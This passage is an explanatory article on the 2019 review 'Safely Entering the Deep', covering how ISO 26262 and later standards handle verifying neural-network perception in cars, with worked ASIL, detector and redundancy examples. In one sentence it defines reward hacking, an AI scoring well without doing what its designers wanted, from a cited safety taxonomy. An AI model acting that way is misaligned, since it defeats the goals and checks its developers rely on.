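# "Safely Entering the Deep": the 2019 RISE review of verification and validation for machine learning in cars

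## What the review asked and why car makers needed an answer

*Safely Entering the Deep* (2019) reviews research on how to check safety-critical systems that rely on machine learning, and presents it alongside the difficulties that Swedish automotive engineers described. Borg, Englund and eight colleagues wrote it while working at four organisations: RISE Research Institutes of Sweden, Blekinge Institute of Technology, the engineering firm QRTECH and the truck maker AB Volvo. They submitted the manuscript in May 2018. The *Journal of Automotive Software Engineering* accepted it on 13 December, they posted it on the preprint server arXiv that same month, and it was the first article in the journal's first issue in 2019.

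Car makers wanted to use deep neural networks, which learn from examples, to recognise people, vehicles and lanes in camera images. Self-driving depends on this kind of perception. But to show that a car's electronics are safe, car makers follow ISO 26262, a 2011 standard whose procedures are designed for software that people write line by line.

### How engineers show that a braking function is safe

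ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning protection against hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. It adapts an older cross-industry standard, IEC 61508, to road vehicles. The first edition applied only to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The second, published in December 2018, also covers trucks and buses, so the standard did not apply to AB Volvo's main products until its engineers had nearly finished working on the review.

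Engineers who follow the standard work down from hazards to requirements to code, and then test their way back up. Throughout, they check whether the system meets its specification (verification) and whether it does what its users and surroundings need (validation). They finish with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. With a good safety case, an assessor can trace a piece of software back to the hazard it helps to prevent.

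For example, Sini and Violante (2020), in *A Simulation-Based Methodology for Aiding Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Hazard Analysis*, used a driving simulator to take an automatic emergency braking function through the early steps. Under Part 3 of the second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the work begins with an item definition, which describes the function. Here the function consists of sensors that measure the gap to the nearest object ahead, logic that detects a coming collision, and brakes. The next step is the hazard analysis, for which Sini and Violante chose one failure, in which the function stops working without warning and the driver, who trusts it, does not brake either.

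They then rated this failure in twelve test situations on three scales. Severity runs from S0 to S3 and depends, in their scheme, on the difference in speed between the two cars at impact, with S3 starting at 36 km/h. Controllability reflects how well a driver could still prevent the crash. They gave C1 where at least four seconds remained and C3 where fewer than three did. Exposure describes how often the situation occurs, and they put it at the maximum, E4, throughout. Four of the results show the range:

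| Situation when the function fails | Speed difference at impact | Time to collision | Ratings | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower car ahead, approach at 50 km/h | 21 km/h | 28 s | S1, C1, E4 | QM |
| Car 12 m ahead brakes gently | 22 km/h | 3.8 s | S1, C2, E4 | A |
| Stationary car ahead, approach at 50 km/h | 42 km/h | 8.9 s | S3, C1, E4 | B |
| Car 12 m ahead brakes hard | 41 km/h | 1.0 s | S3, C3, E4 | D |

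The last column gives the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which runs from A to D and sets how strict development and testing must be. QM, for "quality management", means that ordinary good practice is enough. Engineers look up the level in a table in the standard. When all the ratings are 1 or above, adding them gives the same result as the table. A sum of ten gives D, nine gives C, eight gives B, seven gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

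Seven of the twelve situations were rated B, and only hard braking at a 12-metre gap was rated D. Sini and Violante assigned B to the whole safety goal (that the system brakes when there are obstacles ahead), arguing that a driver who follows that closely is misusing the system. This seems debatable, because engineers normally give a safety goal the strictest level among the hazards it covers, and they had rated the tailgating case at maximum exposure. They also left out the opposite failure, braking for an obstacle that is not there, though a camera system can detect a false obstacle as easily as it can miss a real one. Debatable choices like these are not unusual. Sini and Violante cite earlier work in which different groups of engineers gave the same safety goal different levels, and sometimes changed their minds about their own.

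The level determines which practices the developers should follow. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reproduces the standard's table on handling errors in software architecture. At ASIL B, the standard recommends graceful degradation, where the system drops its less important functions to keep the vital ones, and makes no recommendation for or against independent parallel redundancy. At ASIL D, it highly recommends both. So the choice between B and D for the braking goal directly affects whether the manufacturer should build a second, separate channel.

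Similar tables cover design, coding, verification and testing. They regulate how carefully the software is developed, but engineers do not have to measure how often the finished program fails. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), Salay and Czarnecki state the underlying principle that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level.

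### What a camera network is, and why the usual checks miss it

A deep neural network is a model with many layers whose behaviour depends on weights learned from data rather than written rules. It receives a camera image as a grid of numbers. Each unit in the first layer, called a "neuron", multiplies some of those numbers by its weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The next layer processes the first layer's outputs in the same way. The last layer produces a score for each category, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". To train the network, engineers run labelled images through it, compare the scores with the labels, and use an algorithm to adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many times.

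Before such networks, specialists had to decide which properties of an image a classifier should use (edges, colours, textures) and write code to extract them. Networks now learn to do this through training, which is a large part of why they became so good at vision. Borg and colleagues report that the best convolutional networks, the type most suited to images, took about five years from 2010 to reach human accuracy in image classification. They also mention a drawback, which is that a modern network may contain hundreds of millions of weights, and nobody can tell from looking at them when it will fail.

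Part 6 of ISO 26262 calls for software to be inspected. In a conventional brake controller, a safety engineer might find a rule such as "if the gap is shorter than the safe distance and the cars are closing, brake", and could compare it with the requirement it implements. The program that runs a neural network contains no such rule, only instructions to multiply, add and pass on results, which would look much the same if the network recognised traffic signs or cats. An inspector can confirm that the arithmetic is right, but everything specific to pedestrians is in the weights, and a single weight has no meaning that a person could compare with a requirement.

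There is also little in the way of a requirement to compare it with. As Salay and Czarnecki point out, following earlier work by Spanfelner and others, nobody can write down a complete rule for what counts as a pedestrian. Training images cannot replace such a rule, because they cover only the cases they show, whereas a specification also covers cases no one has thought of. Rare, dangerous situations are also the most likely to be scarce in the training set. Partial rules are still possible. Salay and colleagues suggest that a pedestrian must be under nine feet tall, which would filter out some false detections.

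Structural code coverage, which measures how much of a program a set of tests has exercised, works no better. Statement coverage counts the lines that ran, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision. The strictest of the standard's three measures, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision by itself. The braking rule above would need three tests: a short gap with the cars closing, a long gap with the cars closing, and a short gap with the cars not closing. Measuring coverage will also expose any branch that no requirement explains.

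In a neural network, the calculation passes through every layer whatever the picture shows, so one photograph of an empty road would run nearly every line of the program. An engineer could report statement coverage close to 100 per cent without having tested the network on a single picture of a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki list substitutes that researchers have proposed, such as neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests activate. This is only loosely analogous to code coverage, because someone can read an untested branch of a program and describe what it does, but no one can generally say what behaviour an inactive neuron stands for.

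Borg and colleagues drew this argument largely from Salay and colleagues, and say so. The 2017 analysis went through the standard and found five places where machine learning causes trouble:

- the definition of a hazard, which leaves out drivers who grow complacent because the assistance works so well;
- the kinds of fault that can occur, since a training set can be faulty too;
- the use of training data where the standard expects a full specification;
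- "end-to-end" designs, in which one network turns camera images straight into steering commands and leaves no separate components to assess;
- the prescribed software techniques, many of which make sense only for conventional code.

Salay and colleagues assessed the 34 techniques that apply to individual software units. About 40 per cent did not apply to machine learning. A ban on using one variable name for several purposes, for example, has no counterpart in a trained model. Others carried over unchanged, including tests at the boundaries of the input range and fault injection, which in a network can mean changing weights at random. Borg and colleagues cite this analysis when they write that source code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing "are not applicable". Salay and colleagues were slightly more lenient about reviews, because they placed the walk-through, a form of review similar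 to inspection, among the techniques that need adapting.

Salay and Czarnecki later tried to separate the two obstacles, the missing specification and the unreadable model, and to put a number on each. For a given ASIL they computed

S = Σ C(m) · R(m) / Σ R(m)

where the sums run over the standard's methods m. R(m) is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one, and C(m) is 1 if the method still works under the obstacle and 0 if it does not. A score of 1 would mean that nothing is lost. With a readable model but no specification, verification scored 0.50 and testing 0.52, averaged over the four levels. With a specification but an unreadable model, testing stayed at 0.97 while verification fell to 0.26. These figures rest on the two researchers' own yes-or-no judgement of each method, so they are best read as rough proportions. They also treat the obstacles one at a time,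 and a pedestrian detector built on a deep network faces both.

Engineers accept a very low rate of random hardware failures because they cannot eliminate them. In software, they can correct any failure on a known test case, so under ISO 26262 each one is serious. Yet a trained network will typically get some of its test images wrong, and retraining it to fix those may change its answers elsewhere. ISO 26262 also does not cover hazards that involve no malfunction in the usual sense, such as a network misreading a foggy image. A companion standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) was still in preparation in 2018.

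### A pre-study with half a million kronor

The review grew out of a small project called SMILE, which the research institute RISE Viktoria in Gothenburg coordinated. The project ran from November 2016 to September 2017, according to *SMILE Safety analysis and verification/validation of MachIne LEarning based systems*, the project record kept by the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova. Vinnova funded it with SEK 500,000, roughly 50,000 euros, through FFI, a programme in which the Swedish state and the vehicle industry jointly fund research.

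The final report, *SMILE* (Englund, Borg and Duran, 2017), lists the participants as RISE Viktoria, its sister institute RISE SICS, QRTECH, Volvo Technology (part of AB Volvo) and Volvo Car Group (a separate company). The 2019 paper adds the engineering consultancy Semcon, perhaps because it also acknowledges the grant for the follow-up project. None of its ten authors is from Volvo Car Group or Semcon.

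Englund and colleagues describe SMILE as a pre-study meant to find out what industry needed, compare that with existing research, and produce a research agenda and an application for a larger project. They filed the application for that project, SMILE II, on 13 June 2017. It concerned a safety cage, in which a run-time detector rejects inputs that look unlike the network's training data and the car falls back on a safe action. They hoped to move the idea from level 2 (a concept on paper) to level 4 (validation in the laboratory) on the usual nine-level scale of technical maturity.

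The review recommends safety cages partly on the strength of a survey of practitioners, but the team had already chosen them when it submitted the application, more than two weeks before the survey opened on 1 July 2017. The survey could still support that choice or cast doubt on it.

### Two questions and four sets of evidence

The project started with broader questions about which methods could guarantee the safe use of machine learning in vehicles, which vehicle functions needed machine learning at all, and what the main barriers were. By the time of the paper, Borg and colleagues had reduced these to two. What is the state of the art in verification and validation of safety-critical systems based on machine learning? And what are the main challenges in engineering safety-critical systems with deep neural networks in the automotive domain? They dropped the word "guarantee" and the question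 of which vehicle functions need machine learning. The first remaining question covers every kind of machine learning in any safety-critical field, while the second is limited to deep neural networks in vehicles.

To answer them, "Safely Entering the Deep" collected four sets of evidence along two tracks, because applied researchers often have to choose between results that matter to industry and results that others can reproduce.

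| Track | From the literature | From practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial relevance | Related work that project members found by informal searching | Findings from six workshops with industry partners |
| Academic rigour | Papers found by snowballing, which follows references and citations from a starting set | Answers to a web survey |

The researchers acknowledge weaknesses in the relevance track: others could not repeat the informal search, and the workshops left only a limited record of how discussions led to findings. They call the tracks independent, which seems too strong. Fourteen papers from the informal search became the starting set for the snowballing, the researchers presented the snowballing results at two of the workshops, and they recruited survey respondents partly from the project's own extended network. Some of the agreement between the tracks may therefore come from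 these connections.

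## How the literature was searched and what it showed

Most systematic reviews start by running a fixed search string on a database and filtering the results. Borg and colleagues chose snowballing because the subject was new and its vocabulary had not settled. Snowballing follows citations, so it depends less on the words researchers use. The papers they found are closely related, but their titles contain terms as different as "adaptive flight control", "verified artificial intelligence" and "situation coverage", and one search string could easily have missed some of them.

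To be included, a paper had to describe the engineering of a system based on machine learning, the system had to be an autonomous cyber-physical one (software that controls something physical, such as a car or an aircraft), and the paper had to deal with verification and validation or with safety analysis. The researchers accepted every kind of machine learning and every industry, because safety-critical uses of deep networks in cars were still a new topic. They left out papers mainly about requirements engineering, software architecture or implementation, an exclusion that affects one of their findings.

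### From 14 papers to 64, more or less

Borg and colleagues found their 14 starting papers through exploratory searches in Google Scholar, but did not list their search terms. One paper describes a test vehicle that drove from Italy to China, another surveys the state of neural network research in 2003 for NASA, and a third presents a deep network for spotting small obstacles on the road. Two come from research on the safety of advanced AI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues, sets out five research problems, and *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses how to make AI systems act in their operators' interests. Borg's team included the latter for its "more philosophical perspective". Neither paper appears to describe the engineering of an autonomous physical system, so the team seems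 to have applied its criteria loosely.

Borg and colleagues describe the starting set as diverse in authors, publishers and venues. But Rob Alexander of the University of York co-wrote four of its 14 papers, all on testing autonomous robots or aircraft. Borg and colleagues mention an overlap for only two of the four.

They then worked backward through each paper's reference list and forward through the papers that cite it, with one pass in each direction making an iteration. Two researchers collected candidates, and two others checked them against the criteria. This is a reasonable guard against one person's preferences, but the team does not report how many candidates it rejected or how often the checkers disagreed.

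Four rounds of snowballing added 13, 18, 13 and 7 papers. Snowballing normally continues until a round finds nothing new, and the team does not say whether it tried a fifth round.

With the starting set, those figures add up to 65, but the paper reports 64 because the label P58 stands for two different papers. Four pairs of entries also share a reference, which leaves 61 distinct works. The preprint that Borg and colleagues posted has the same errors. In some pairs, one entry may have the wrong reference rather than being a duplicate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, for instance, appears again in the third iteration among papers on flight control, and its first author has the same surname, Taylor, as the NASA survey's author. So the search probably found between 61 and 65 papers. The exact total matters little, but the same labels connect papers to categories in the results,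 where mistakes are harder to detect.

### Seven kinds of challenge, five kinds of solution

The original plan was to sort the challenges with the scheme in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, and the solutions with one by the machine learning researcher Kush Varshney. The first scheme has five problems: avoiding negative side effects, avoiding reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designers wanted), overseeing a system when checking it takes a lot of time or money, exploring safely, and staying reliable when conditions differ from training. Varshney's has four strategies: removing the hazard from the design, keeping a margin of safety, making sure failures are safe, and adding procedures such as audits.

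Neither scheme covered the papers the search found. Borg and colleagues do not explain the mismatch in detail, but part of the reason is probably that most of Amodei and colleagues' problems concern systems that act in pursuit of a goal. Their list has no obvious place for the difficulty of writing test cases for a flight controller, for example. Borg's team therefore built its own categories from the papers as it read them.

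| Challenge | What it covers | Challenges found | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-space explosion | The very large number of possible inputs | 6 | 4 |
| Robustness | Operation under invalid inputs or stressful conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Requirements specification | Stating what the learned behaviour should be | 3 | 2 |
| Test specification | Designing test cases, for example when outputs vary | 3 | 3 |
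| Systems engineering | Combining learned and conventional components | 2 | 2 |
| Transparency | The black-box nature of the model | 2 | 2 |
| Adversarial attacks | Inputs that someone designs to fool the model | 1 | 1 |

These 21 challenges come from only eight papers, three of which the team had picked by hand for the starting set. A 2004 NASA report by Gupta and colleagues contributes to five of the seven categories, Seshia and colleagues' *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) contributes to four, and every category draws on at least one of the two. With so few sources, one more paper could have changed the order, so the lead of state-space explosion over robustness is very weak evidence of what researchers in general worried about.

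The US Air Force study in the starting set lists "state-space explosion" as the first of its four main problems, but the review does not count the study in that category.

Borg and colleagues conclude that academics stress state-space explosion and the lack of transparency, while industry stresses robustness. But their own counts put robustness second and transparency near the bottom. They base the claim about transparency on a different measure, the number of proposed solutions that address each challenge, which they show as bands of varying thickness in a diagram, without giving the numbers. This measures what researchers tried to solve, which may not be what they considered most important.

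The solutions have a broader base of 34 papers:

| Solution | What it covers | Proposals found | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal methods | Mathematical proof that a specification holds | 8 | 8 |
| Control theory | Verification with the methods of automatic control | 7 | 8 |
| Probabilistic methods | Estimates of uncertainty, Bayesian analysis, confidence intervals | 7 | 9 |
| Test case design | Ways to create effective tests, such as genetic algorithms | 5 | 5 |
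| Process guidelines | Advice on collecting training data or planning tests | 4 | 4 |

The team put one other proposal, deployment on real roads, in its own category. More than a third of the papers appear in neither table, so they affected the publication statistics but not the lists of challenges and solutions.

Three of the five papers on test case design are by Alexander and came from the starting set. Borg and colleagues contrast the small number of papers on testing with the views of practitioners, who rated simulated test cases as the most promising approach. That contrast depends partly on the starting set. The review would have found even fewer papers on testing without Alexander's three, and might have found many more from a different starting set.

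Some papers also appear to be in the wrong category. One is listed under formal methods, although its title contains "using a Bayesian approach" and the definition of probabilistic methods includes Bayesian analysis. The next paper in the numbering, *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, is listed under probabilistic methods, so perhaps the two labels were swapped. This would not change the totals, but a reader who uses the labels to find papers may reach the wrong ones.

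None of the solutions addressed requirements specification or systems engineering, which Borg and colleagues call a research gap. The search could not have shown this gap reliably, because the team had excluded papers mainly about requirements engineering or software architecture, where one would expect to find such solutions. The gap may well be real, though, since Salay and Czarnecki also treat the missing specification as a central obstacle.

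Two researchers also scored the papers for rigour and industrial relevance with a published method. Neither the journal version nor the preprint contains the scores, which would have helped readers separate a proof or a flight test from a short position paper. In both versions, Borg and colleagues say they will cover the main threats to validity at the end of the discussion, but they don't. They do name two threats earlier, where they describe the search. The choice of starting papers could bias the whole collection, and the search could miss relevant work if groups of researchers mostly cite each other.

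### Two waves of research

The second of those threats probably shaped the review's best-known historical finding, that publication peaked twice. Borg and colleagues report 29 papers from 2002 to 2007, mostly on neural networks in flight controllers, and 25 from 2013 to 2016, mostly on cars. Of all 64 papers, 19 were not about a particular industry, and some of those were published during the two peaks.

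The reference list contains 27 distinct papers from the first period, or 29 if two repeated references are counted twice. Johann Schumann or Stephen Jacklin, who both worked on adaptive flight control, co-wrote 11 of the 27, so much of the early peak comes from one well-connected group. The team had also added the 2003 NASA survey to the starting set to reach research from those years.

In the later period, 12 of the 25 papers were starting papers. Judging by their titles, ten of the 25 concern road vehicles, making cars the largest field but not the majority. The team had chosen five of those ten itself. Snowballing alone found about twice as many papers from the earlier period as from the later one. The search shows that aerospace researchers had worked seriously on checking neural networks a decade before car makers needed to, but it does not measure how much either industry published.

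### The Air Force study

Borg and colleagues considered *Air Force Research Laboratory Test and Evaluation, Verification and Validation* (2014), by Clark, Kearns and colleagues, the closest work in the starting set to their own. The report describes a year-long study of how test methods would have to change for autonomous systems. The study included three workshops, one each for industry, academia and government agencies, and identified four "enduring problems".

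The first challenge is state-space explosion. An autonomous system may keep learning, so the same input can produce different outputs over time, and engineers cannot test every decision it might make. The environment is also unpredictable, and a system that can respond to events its designers did not foresee has even more possible behaviours. Adaptive systems may also behave in ways nobody intended. Finally, people and machines have to hand control to each other, which is hard to design for when no one knows in advance how the machine will act.

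Clark and colleagues called for research in five directions:

- building up safety evidence from early development through to operational tests, so that later stages can reuse it;
- formal proofs during development, to reduce the amount of testing needed afterwards;
- more precise ways to write requirements, from which tools could generate tests;
- run-time checks that restrict what the system may do;
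- better methods for combining different kinds of evidence in one safety case.

The fourth is close to the safety cage the Swedish team wanted to build. Borg and colleagues treat the study as confirmation of their own results, matching its first problem to the state-space explosion they found in the literature and its second to the robustness that practitioners asked for. The match is plausible but inexact, because an unpredictable environment is a cause of trouble, while robustness is a property of a component. The study was also one of the eight papers behind the challenge counts, so it does not independently support those counts.

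### What cars can learn from aircraft

Borg and colleagues base their advice on the first wave of papers. They recommend that car makers learn from aerospace engineers who had tried to fit neural networks into DO-178B, the safety standard for airborne software. The review relies mainly on a book that Brian Taylor edited in 2006 for a NASA-sponsored project, which identifies five areas where existing practice had to change: configuration management, requirements, design specifications, the development cycle and testing.

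Three of these carry over easily to a pedestrian detector. Configuration management has to track the training data, the network architecture and the learning algorithm as well as the code, because a change to any of them can produce a different network. Design documents have to record and justify those choices. Engineers train a network repeatedly until it reaches some target, so each round has to include checking.

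Requirements and testing are harder to transfer. Taylor's book distinguishes control requirements, which cover how a network should acquire and use knowledge, from knowledge requirements, which cover what that knowledge should be. Testers then check whether the network has learned what the knowledge requirements specify, but a pedestrian detector lacks such a specification.

The technical methods depend even more on the kind of network. Many of the flight controllers kept learning in the air. In one NASA project, a modified F-15 flew with a network that adapted to a simulated failure of a stabilator, a movable tail surface that controls pitch. The main worry with such a system is that learning could make the aircraft unstable. One way to rule this out is Lyapunov analysis, which Yerramalla and colleagues applied to an adaptive flight controller in 2003. In its basic form, the engineer takes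 the error e between the aircraft's actual and desired response and looks for a function V such that

V(0) = 0, V(e) > 0 for every other e, and dV/dt ≤ 0 as the system runs.

V works somewhat like a measure of energy. If it can never increase, an error that starts small stays small. To prove this, the engineer needs equations for how the aircraft moves and how the network changes its weights.

The control-theory proposals are one of the larger groups in the review, but most have no direct use in perception. They could still help with learned steering or braking. A camera network in a car usually has fixed weights once it is on the road, so the danger is that it misreads an image rather than that its learning becomes unstable. No equation of motion relates the pixels to the presence of a pedestrian. The input is also much larger, since a colour image with a million pixels contains three million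 numbers, whereas a controller typically works with a small set of measurements such as speed and pitch.

Borg and colleagues advise car makers to extend requirements and tests to cover the "adaptive behavior" of deep networks. This is not quite consistent with their statement that their discussion is mostly limited to networks trained before deployment.

Run-time monitoring is a more promising technique to adapt from flight control to cars. Several of the flight-control papers describe tools that estimate during flight how far the network can be trusted. A monitor for a car's camera images, however, has to recognise unfamiliar scenes, not just unusual readings from a few sensors.

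Aerospace engineers had not solved the certification problem either. They could offer car makers experience and a good list of problems, but no accepted procedure. In a 2015 report for NASA, Bhattacharyya and colleagues still considered a complete set of requirements the most difficult challenge for adaptive systems. They also found it unclear what code coverage would mean for AI algorithms, much as Salay and colleagues later did for cars.

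### Aviation's standards in 2026

Aviation still has no finished standard for machine learning. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019, the year the review appeared. The committee first produced a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which examined how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. Borg and colleagues had come to much the same conclusion about ISO 26262.

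The committee then began writing a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for developing and assuring aircraft systems with machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened a draft to comments from 1 August until mid-September 2025. In August 2025 the committee expected to publish the standard in June 2026, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), SAE International and EUROCAE's slides for a meeting with the US aviation regulator. But in October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, are due in mid-2027.

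The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working on rules in parallel. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explains that learned behaviour may be difficult to describe fully by the usual method of passing requirements down from system to component. The agency asks for evidence of how developers selected and labelled their data, robustness tests, and monitoring in operation. It also asks for configuration control, which Taylor's book had recommended twenty years earlier.

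EASA sorts AI systems by the role they leave to people. At level 1 the system assists a person, at level 2 it makes some decisions under human oversight, and at level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. The agency proposed its first detailed specifications on 10 November 2025. They cover systems that assist or cooperate with people (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). Comments closed in March 2026, and in September the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

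A driverless car would be closest to level 3, which those specifications leave out. EASA first addressed level 3 in June 2026, in draft guidance open to comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The aviation guidance most relevant to the cars Borg and colleagues had in mind is therefore the least settled.

Some knowledge has also moved from automotive research to aviation. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), whose acknowledgements thank members of the joint aviation committee, draws on earlier work about pedestrian detection at crossings and the validation of automated driving.

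## What engineers said in the workshops and the survey

During the literature search, the researchers met the project's industry partners about once a month. Borg and colleagues count six workshops, though the project's final report gives six in one place and five in another. Englund and colleagues held one workshop jointly with ESPLANADE, a larger Swedish project on safety methods for autonomous vehicles, and about 30 people attended. Three themes emerged from the workshops: how to make a network robust, how to combine it with conventional parts, and how to verify and validate the result.

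### An animal in front of the car

Robustness came up in most of the discussions, though participants tended to use the word loosely to mean "something you can trust". The researchers gave everyone the same simple example to start from, a camera network that detects whether an animal is in the picture.

Borg and colleagues give no figures for this case, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the camera records 10,000 frames, 100 of which show an animal, and the detector is right 99 per cent of the time both on frames with an animal and on frames without one.

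| | Detector reports an animal | Detector reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Animal present (100 frames) | 99 | 1 missed animal |
| No animal present (9,900 frames) | 99 false alarms | 9,801 |

The detector is right in 99 per cent of frames, but half of its 198 alarms are false. A detector that never reported an animal would also be right in 99 per cent of frames.

If the detector misses an animal, the car may hit it, and if the detector reports an animal that isn't there, the car may brake hard and be struck from behind. Engineers can set the detector to raise fewer false alarms, but it will then miss more animals.

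A car does not always act wrongly when its network misreads a frame. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020) distinguishes network errors from vehicle failures, such as unnecessary braking. The braking logic could wait until several frames in a row show an animal. This would remove isolated false alarms, but it would delay braking and would not help when low sun causes errors in every frame for several seconds. The workshop participants wanted few errors of either kind, even at dusk, in rain or in glare. Borg's team concluded that researchers still had to work out how to specify and verify an acceptable level of error.

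The participants agreed that no network could be robust without carefully chosen training data. The images have to suit the number, quality, position, orientation and aperture of the cameras, as well as the country where the vehicle will drive. Because makers of both cars and trucks took part, the participants also discussed, but did not settle, whether images taken from a car could be used for a truck or whether the truck maker should collect its own from a higher camera position. One idea was to train a network in stages, first on simulated images, then on public collections of road scenes, and finally on images from the region where the vehicle will operate. This would require a way to measure how well the training data match the operating environment.

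### Conventional parts around the network

The researchers repeatedly reminded participants that a network is only one part of a vehicle, and that other parts can make up for its mistakes. Participants discussed the safety cage most. They also discussed redundancy, such as using several learned models for the same task or several kinds of sensor to monitor the same road.

A later example from BMW shows how much redundancy might achieve. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, imagine a car with a camera, a lidar and a radar that brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. The estimated miss probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, which is like adding one miss and two encounters to each count, so that a sensor with no misses does not get a probability of zero. The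 car fails to brake when at least two sensors miss:

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

Engineers testing only the complete car would need about 100,000 successful stops in a row, a hundred times as many encounters, to reach the same estimate. But the calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, and fog that affects the camera and the lidar together would make the true figure worse than the estimate.

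### Four questions about ISO 26262

On verification and validation, the participants asked for a more formal way to write requirements, tools for managing networks over their lifetime, and automatic generation of test cases. They also raised four questions that ISO 26262 did not answer. Two later ISO documents are relevant to these questions. ISO published SOTIF in January 2019 as a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional document for industries that need guidance quickly, and in 2022 as a full standard, ISO 21448. In December 2024 it published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*.

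**Is a network a software unit or a component?** In ISO 26262, a unit is the smallest piece of software that developers can test on its own, and components are made up of units. The classification matters because the 34 techniques that Salay and colleagues assessed apply to units, while the rest of the standard's 75 apply to the architecture. SOTIF does not help much because, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks.

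ISO/PAS 8800 avoids the problem by introducing new terms. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that a trained network is an "AI model" inside an "AI system", and that both fall under ISO/PAS 8800. Conventional code that prepares the network's input stays under ISO 26262, even though it belongs to the same AI system. This settles which rules apply, but where the units are inside a network is less clear. ISO covers that in an informative annex, which gives guidance but no requirements.

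Treating a misclassification as a hardware failure is attractive because ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for hardware failures, which would give engineers a permitted error rate. But those targets apply only to random failures. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that for software the standard considers only systematic failures. These have a definite cause that only a change in design or process can remove. A neural network's errors fit neither category well. A network with fixed weights will normally misread the same image in the same way every time, as faulty software would. But the images it receives on the road depend partly on chance, so its errors also have a rate.

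SOTIF puts misclassifications in a separate category. A later paper from the SMILE projects, *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022), gives them as an example of a "functional insufficiency", a weakness in a function that is working as designed. ISO/PAS 8800 also lists insufficient outputs separately from systematic errors and random hardware errors. Misclassifications are therefore not random hardware errors, and the hardware targets do not apply to them.

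Manufacturers set their own criterion for how much risk may remain. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), they then look for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, and plan tests to show that the vehicle meets the criterion. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists several principles for choosing a criterion, including that the automated function should be at least as safe overall as what it replaces.

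The hard part is turning a criterion for the whole vehicle into a number for the network. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) suggests doing this with fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes. Werling and colleagues find ISO 21448 vague on this step for cars that let the driver stop watching the road, and they criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already done it. The problem is smaller when the driver stays attentive. Their example is a lane-keeping system that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours, a rate that a manufacturer can check in road tests.

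**What does test coverage mean for a network?** Neuron coverage, one of the substitutes for code coverage that Salay and Czarnecki listed, has turned out to be a poor one. Henriksson and colleagues object that artificial test images can raise it without resembling the unfamiliar inputs a car would meet. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) cites early experiments that found no significant correlation between coverage measures and a network's performance or its resistance to adversarial attacks. It also objects that, even with a better measure, test images with the same gaps as the training images can activate nearly every neuron and still leave out important situations. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers have nevertheless proposed many such measures since 2017.

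The newer standards deal more with data and situations. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 calls for checks on the quality and coverage of training and test data. Under SOTIF, engineers classify situations as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe, and try to shrink the two unsafe groups. This seems to suit a pedestrian detector better, because engineers can at least check whether they have tested it in rain or at dusk. But they cannot list the unknown situations, so each manufacturer still has to argue that its tests are sufficient.

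**Which accuracy metrics should be requirements?** The invented animal detector has 99 per cent overall accuracy and 99 per cent recall (the share of animals it finds), but only 50 per cent precision (the share of its alarms that are correct). Skoglund and colleagues recommend measures such as precision and recall, with a confidence interval. Because only 100 frames show an animal, the detector's 95 per cent interval for recall runs from about 94.6 to 99.97 per cent. This interval is optimistic because it treats the frames as independent, which successive video frames are not.

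ISO/PAS 8800 covers metrics and thresholds in its clause on deriving safety requirements, and an annex describes typical metrics. Metrics and thresholds can therefore serve as requirements, but engineers have to justify the values themselves. ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for the document to set detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres with an error of at most one metre. This requirement is precise, but current perception systems will sometimes violate it, so it also needs a permitted failure rate.

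### New standards or patches?

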